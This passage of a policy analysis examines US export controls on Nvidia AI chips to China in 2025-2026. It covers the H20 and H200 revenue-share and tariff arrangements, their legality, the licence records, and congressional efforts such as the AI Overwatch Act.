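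Egan proposes reducing demand for it by giving partners better access to American AI services and using technical methods to keep their data private from the provider. This addresses some governments' worries about spying, but not others' worries about being cut off, because a provider can stop a service even if it can't see the data.

The November rule has made it harder for some countries' governments to buy their own chips. The Malaysian or Brazilian government must now apply for a US licence, while an American cloud company can bring the same chips into the country by filing a report. Rhodium criticises American policy for assuming that governments will readily trade sovereignty for access to technology. They have mostly done so up to now, but only because nobody else could supply them.

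### When hosts might stop cooperating

Host countries are unlikely to buy Chinese AI chips on a large scale before the early 2030s, the earliest that China might meet its own demand for them. Huawei would then have a reason to look for customers abroad, and countries could use its offers to get better terms from Washington even if they kept buying from Nvidia.

Before then, a host is more likely to accept US conditions formally but do little to check that they are followed. Malaysia's officials want American approval, but they also want the jobs and investment that Chinese tenants bring, and they do not yet know who those tenants are. Nvidia already limits its cloud partners' Chinese business to 49 percent of their services, yet suspected evasion went on for years. The mid-February deadline will be an early test. Malaysia will have a commercial reason to keep Chinese tenants out if American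 customers have begun to fill Johor's data centres by then. If the buildings are half empty, operators will be tempted to let their old tenants return through intermediaries.

Continued compliance also depends heavily on whether Washington keeps the rule. An analyst quoted by CNA called it a "fresh bargaining chip" for President Trump, who was about to meet President Xi when BIS announced it. If Trump traded it away for rare earths or a trade deal, Chinese companies could rent chips again. Operators that had given up Chinese customers would have lost money for nothing and would be slower to comply the next time.

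## Security, revenue and competitiveness as reasons for US chip policy

President Trump might trade away the remote-access rule because his administration has used chip controls for several purposes. It has withheld AI chips from China to limit what Chinese armed forces and AI labs can do. It has also allowed chip sales in return for money, used controls to win concessions in trade talks, and approved sales to help American companies keep their customers.

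These aims lead to different decisions about the same chip, as the H200 shows:

| Aim | Should Nvidia sell the H200 to China? | What a payment to Washington changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deny military and frontier AI capability | No, unless China already has plenty of chips as good | Nothing, because the chip is just as useful to the buyer |
| Raise revenue | Yes, as many as possible | It is the reason for the sale |
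| Gain leverage in trade talks | Only if Beijing gives something in return | Little, because the concession matters more |
| Keep American companies ahead | Yes for chipmakers, no for the AI companies that compete with the buyers | It makes Huawei's chips relatively cheaper or cuts Nvidia's profit |

Revenue conflicts most directly with security, because every chip sale to China that earns the government money also adds to China's compute. Using controls as leverage conflicts with security too, because Washington can bargain with a control only if it is willing to lift it, and once lifted, the control no longer denies China the capability.

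### The H20 and the 15 percent share

The administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China with a licence requirement in April 2025, agreed to allow them again in July and asked for 15 percent of the revenue in August, although the chip had not changed. Trump explained the charge by saying he had told Nvidia, "I want you to pay us as a country something". Sánchez, Doggett and Thompson (2025), three House Democrats, quoted this remark in a letter asking him to cancel the deal.

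Reuters' *Taking 15% Cut of Nvidia's China Sales Creates New Risks* (2025) reported that companies had never before been able to pay to avoid a security control. Democratic congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi warned that the 15% deal signaled to China and US allies that US security principles were "negotiable for the right fee", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

The deal raised almost no money. Nvidia shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter to July 2025, according to Fortune (2025). It sold about $50 million worth in the next quarter, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call. A 15 percent share of that would be about $7.5 million.

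### The H200 and the 25 percent tariff

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the government. Two measures put this into effect in January. BIS released a rule moving the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review, and a day later Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on such chips entering the United States (Mayer Brown, 2026).

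To get case-by-case review, an exporter has to meet several conditions, which BIS sets out in the rule:

- **Performance:** The chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X meet these limits, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not.
- **Availability:** The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia cannot design a new one to fit the limits.
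- **American customers:** Sales to China must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users.
- **Volume:** Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States.
- **Users:** The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users linked to China, Russia and several other countries.
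- **Testing:** An independent laboratory in the United States must check the chips' performance, though it may test a sample of each batch.

The first condition serves security, and the third protects American AI companies. The volume limit is meant to keep China from overtaking the United States, but it is set separately for each chip model. American companies have mostly moved on to newer chips, so the limit depends largely on how many H200s they bought in the past.

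### Chips approved and chips delivered

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence records for December 2025 to 11 May 2026. The approvals covered far more chips than Nvidia later delivered.

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Companies sought permission to sell | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved | 879,000 |
| Delivered by May 2026 | None |
| Nvidia's sales in the quarter to 25 October | Roughly 90,000, estimated from $2.4 billion of revenue |
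| Shipments since mid-November | None from Nvidia |

Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The October figure assumes that every chip was an H200 sold at about $27,000. That figure is hard to reconcile with reports that 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission, because those alone would be worth about $16 billion. Nvidia may not have recorded most of them as sales, or the reports may overstate their number.

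The approvals cover at least 879,000 H100-equivalents, about as much computing power as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. To stay within the volume limit, Nvidia and AMD together would need to have shipped nearly 1.8 million of the same chips to American customers.

Tencent got approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to the Chinese military, and together account for 31 percent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, the former official who estimated Huawei's output, called that share "astonishing". But RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) points out that the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD only in June, after the period the records cover. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, so about 17 percent of the approved chips were for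 a company the Pentagon had already named. The list does not forbid sales, but Commerce approved Tencent's chips knowing the Pentagon's view of the company.

Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed H200s but did not say why. Dilin Wu, an analyst quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, thought the company wanted to reassure regulators after the scandal over Jensen Huang and Megaspeed. Nvidia gave up little by stopping, since these sales had brought in about 2 percent of its revenue and Beijing was already blocking most of the chips.

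The government's share was also small, at a quarter of $2.4 billion, or $600 million. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered all the approved chips at $27,000 each, Washington would have collected about $5.9 billion. Even that is only about half a percent of the $1.15 trillion that the House's defence bill for 2027 authorises. Revenue on this scale is a poor reason to change a security policy, though it may have made the change easier to defend to voters.

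### Whether Washington may charge for an export licence

The Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging any fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence, which posed a legal problem for the 15 percent deal. Even the White House said the Commerce Department was still working out whether the deal was legal, Tom's Hardware reported.

The 25 percent charge is a tariff on chips entering the United States. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan and would not normally pass through the United States on their way to China, but the January rule requires US testing, and the tariff is due when the chips arrive for it. The tariff exempts chips for American data centres, research, public agencies and most other domestic uses, so in practice it may apply only to chips bound for China or other foreign buyers.

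In *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, Dong (2026), a lawyer at the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, argues that the tariff is still a licence fee, collected at customs. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) is more cautious. It found no court decision interpreting the ban on fees, and it sets out a possible defence. A court might not treat the tariff as a licence fee, because it might also fall on some chips imported for American use and Nvidia could avoid it by making the chips in the United States.

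The tariff also needs its own legal basis. Trump relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Supreme Court has accepted that this power includes tariffs. But the government requires these imports and taxes them without trying to reduce them. Dong argues that this makes the tariff a tax, which only Congress can impose.

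The Constitution also forbids any tax on exports. A charge for a government service, such as a harbour fee, can be exempt, but only if it roughly matches the cost of the service, which a percentage of a chip's value does not. The H20 deal might have avoided the ban because those chips could go straight from Taiwan to China without becoming American exports. Sending the H200 through the United States made it possible to call the charge an import tariff, but it also made the chips American exports. Congress could change the law on licence fees, but it could not authorise a tax on exports.

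Nvidia has little reason to sue, because the government could respond by refusing the licences. By March 2026 two Nvidia shareholders had gone to court in Delaware, but only to see company records. Dong thinks others could sue, including cloud companies that lose Chinese customers, AI companies that compete with the buyers, and states that collect less tax from Nvidia. The companies would have to persuade a judge that the licences harmed them and that BIS would not have granted the licences without the payment. A state would instead have to show that the charge itself had reduced its tax revenue. If a court removed only the charge, the H200 would still be eligible for sale, and the ruling would not resolve the security question.

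### The administration's defence

Administration officials deny that the aims conflict. Kessler says in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that export controls should change as technology does, and that selling the H200 under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Trump promised gains for American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

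Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, at first supported the decision to allow Nvidia sales to China. Fox News' *Trump's green light for Nvidia sales to China sparks alarm* reported that, after a private conversation with Kessler, Mast said the administration had a specific strategy to raise America's market share and widen its lead in AI. Those two goals are the argument for selling China chips one generation behind the newest.

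The administration did hold to part of that strategy. Nvidia also asked to sell Blackwell chips to China but did not get approval, according to Mathur (2026), *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*. Too few H200s were delivered to change the balance of compute much, but Beijing's refusal to let most H200s in limited deliveries more than the American conditions did.

The conditions look weaker in practice than as written. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low in every application, according to the House committee. In early 2026 Commerce shared its planned conditions with Nvidia, which asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments. Tim Teter, a Nvidia lawyer, then presented the Chinese companies' position to American agencies at Kessler's request, according to the committee's summary of his testimony in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech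 giants gave US government feedback*. Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, and it is unclear whether Commerce accepted any of the proposed changes. Still, officials received the buyers' views while deciding how closely to monitor those buyers. Reuters also found that a Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s in October despite being on an American blacklist.

### When a control becomes a bargaining chip

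Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrats on the committees that oversee export controls, argued that the government's decision to license H200 sales to China contradicted existing law. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the United States should restrict goods that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. In a letter quoted in Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military*, they noted that the Justice Department had recently called H200s "integral to modern military applications".

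*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, argues that the Biden and Trump administrations both treated chips as a prize to withhold or trade. It says allies cannot plan because Trump has relaxed the rules while some in Congress have tried to tighten them. European politicians make a similar complaint when Washington asks ASML to give up sales while permitting Nvidia's.

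Chatham House also argues that AI has outgrown controls on hardware, because developers can get more out of the same chips. This argument is less convincing, because the institute accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources, and Chinese developers have since delayed models for lack of chips. Chatham House proposes adding controls on cloud access and on who may use the most capable models. But these would be no more durable than the chip controls if a president could also trade them away.

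Bargaining over export controls can also serve security. When Washington lifted its licence requirement for chip-design software in July 2025, it regained supplies of Chinese rare earth magnets, which American weapons makers also need. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how much each side's restrictions were harming the other. But it also gave Beijing reason to think that restricting supplies can undo an American control, and Washington later suspended its rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in a similar exchange. These reversals make it harder for American officials to persuade a Dutch minister or a Malaysian data centre operator that a new control will last.

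### From the Gain AI Act to the AI Overwatch Act

Congress first tried to limit the president's discretion in 2025. The Gain AI Act, from the Republican senator Jim Banks, would have given American companies priority over Chinese buyers for AI chips. Nvidia led a campaign against it with White House support, and negotiators left it out of that year's defence bill, as Eastland recounts. The January rule then added a similar condition, requiring exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders, but Commerce can drop that condition at any time.

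Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, the same month he defended the H200 decision. The bill has changed several times since. The first draft would have required Commerce to notify Congress before allowing the sale to China of any chip at least as good as the H20, in a process similar to that for large arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). In March the Congressional Research Service described the bill as banning licences for certain chips unless Congress passed a resolution approving them.

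Under the arms-sale procedure, Congress can vote to block a sale, but the president can veto that vote, and opponents then need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. Congress has never stopped a sale this way. If sales instead required congressional approval, the president would have to win a vote before each one could go ahead.

The latest version of the bill would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say the revised bill would ban the most advanced chips permanently. The negotiators had not released the text by 4 December. Under either account, the bill appears to leave the H200, which caused the dispute, to case-by-case review. Trump has repeatedly said he does not want China to buy Blackwells, so the bar would mainly prevent him from allowing those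 sales if he changed his mind.

### The defence bill in December 2026

On 3 December, negotiators agreed to include the three chip bills in the defence bill. As of 5 December, both houses still had to vote on the final text and Trump had to sign it.

The defence bill is a good vehicle for chip measures because Congress has passed one every year for half a century. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of Brookings says he thinks Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill, because Trump wants more defence spending and money for the war in Iran. In the same report, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing. That estimate is probably too low given the agreement on 3 December.

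Disputes unrelated to chips could still delay the defence bill. In July the House narrowly passed its version, with most Democrats opposed because of the war. Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's version. House Republicans also arranged to attach a voter identification bill to the defence bill, and Trump said he would sign nothing else until he received the voter identification bill (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

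Support for tighter controls began before the Nvidia scandal. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 (Roll Call, 2026). Most Republicans avoided criticising Trump's chip sales in public at the time, but many were uneasy in private, according to sources cited in Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). The scandal made it easier for them to voice their concerns publicly.

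### Steadier controls or rigid ones

The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that a ban written into law would be harder to trade away than a BIS rule, which the administration can change without notice, and would give companies and allies a firmer basis for planning. But it warns that laws tend to weaken in practice when an administration applies them reluctantly.

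Recent evidence supports that warning. Congress banned licence fees in 2018, but the administration found a way to collect 25 percent. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or leave the market, and Trump put off enforcing the law for most of 2025. A flat ban on a class of chips would be harder to get round than a general instruction to protect security. Dong notes that the law shields most of BIS's decisions from challenge, but courts can still review actions that break a clear and specific prohibition. A ban on Blackwell licences would be such a prohibition, while "case-by-case review" is not.

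The same clarity becomes a problem when technology changes. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to fall just below the October 2022 limits, and BIS took a year to restrict them. If those limits had been in a statute, Congress would have needed to pass another law. A statute can avoid this by setting only minimum controls, which BIS may exceed but not weaken. As Eastland describes it, the AI Overwatch Act would work this way, because BIS could still refuse licences for weaker chips.

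An 18-month bar that began this winter would run until about mid-2028. Huawei's Ascend 970, due that year, may come close to Nvidia's B200, an early Blackwell. If Huawei keeps to its schedule, the bar would end about when a single Blackwell stopped being much better than what China could make. But China would still have far fewer chips, so large sales could shift the balance even then.

A fixed ban also leaves less room for diplomacy. A president who wanted Beijing to accept limits on dangerous AI development could not offer Blackwells in return without asking Congress first. This is a real drawback to people who think such an agreement is the best use of an American lead, but those who fear that Trump would trade the chips for soybean purchases see the restriction as the purpose of the bill.

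### The Democratic majorities in January

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Republican leaders therefore have a reason to settle the terms in this year's defence bill while they still run the negotiations.

The new Democratic majorities could block any legislation Trump sought to loosen a ban, but would find it harder to impose a stricter one. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and, at the current count, 31 Republican representatives. The committee vote in January suggests that enough Republicans might support chip controls, but they could be less willing to defy Trump on a bill that Democrats had written. If the measures are dropped from this year's bill, next year's defence bill would be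 the most likely place to try again.

Democrats will gain more power over how the administration applies the rules. In December 2025 Rep. Gregory Meeks and Warren demanded the H200 licence records under a provision that entitles a committee's senior minority member to see them, according to Meeks's office. Mast's committee released the figures to the public 11 months later. With a majority, Democrats can decide for themselves whether to release such records and can call officials to testify under oath. Senior Democrats have promised to investigate the administration and Nvidia, including the company's reported $25 million gift towards a White House ballroom.

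That scrutiny should make quiet approvals riskier for Commerce, even for chips the law still allows it to license. It could also make export controls more partisan, weakening the cross-party support they have had since 2022. If the Blackwell bar becomes law and ends in mid-2028, the Congress that takes office in January will have to decide whether to extend it. Trump will still be president, and an extension would need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.
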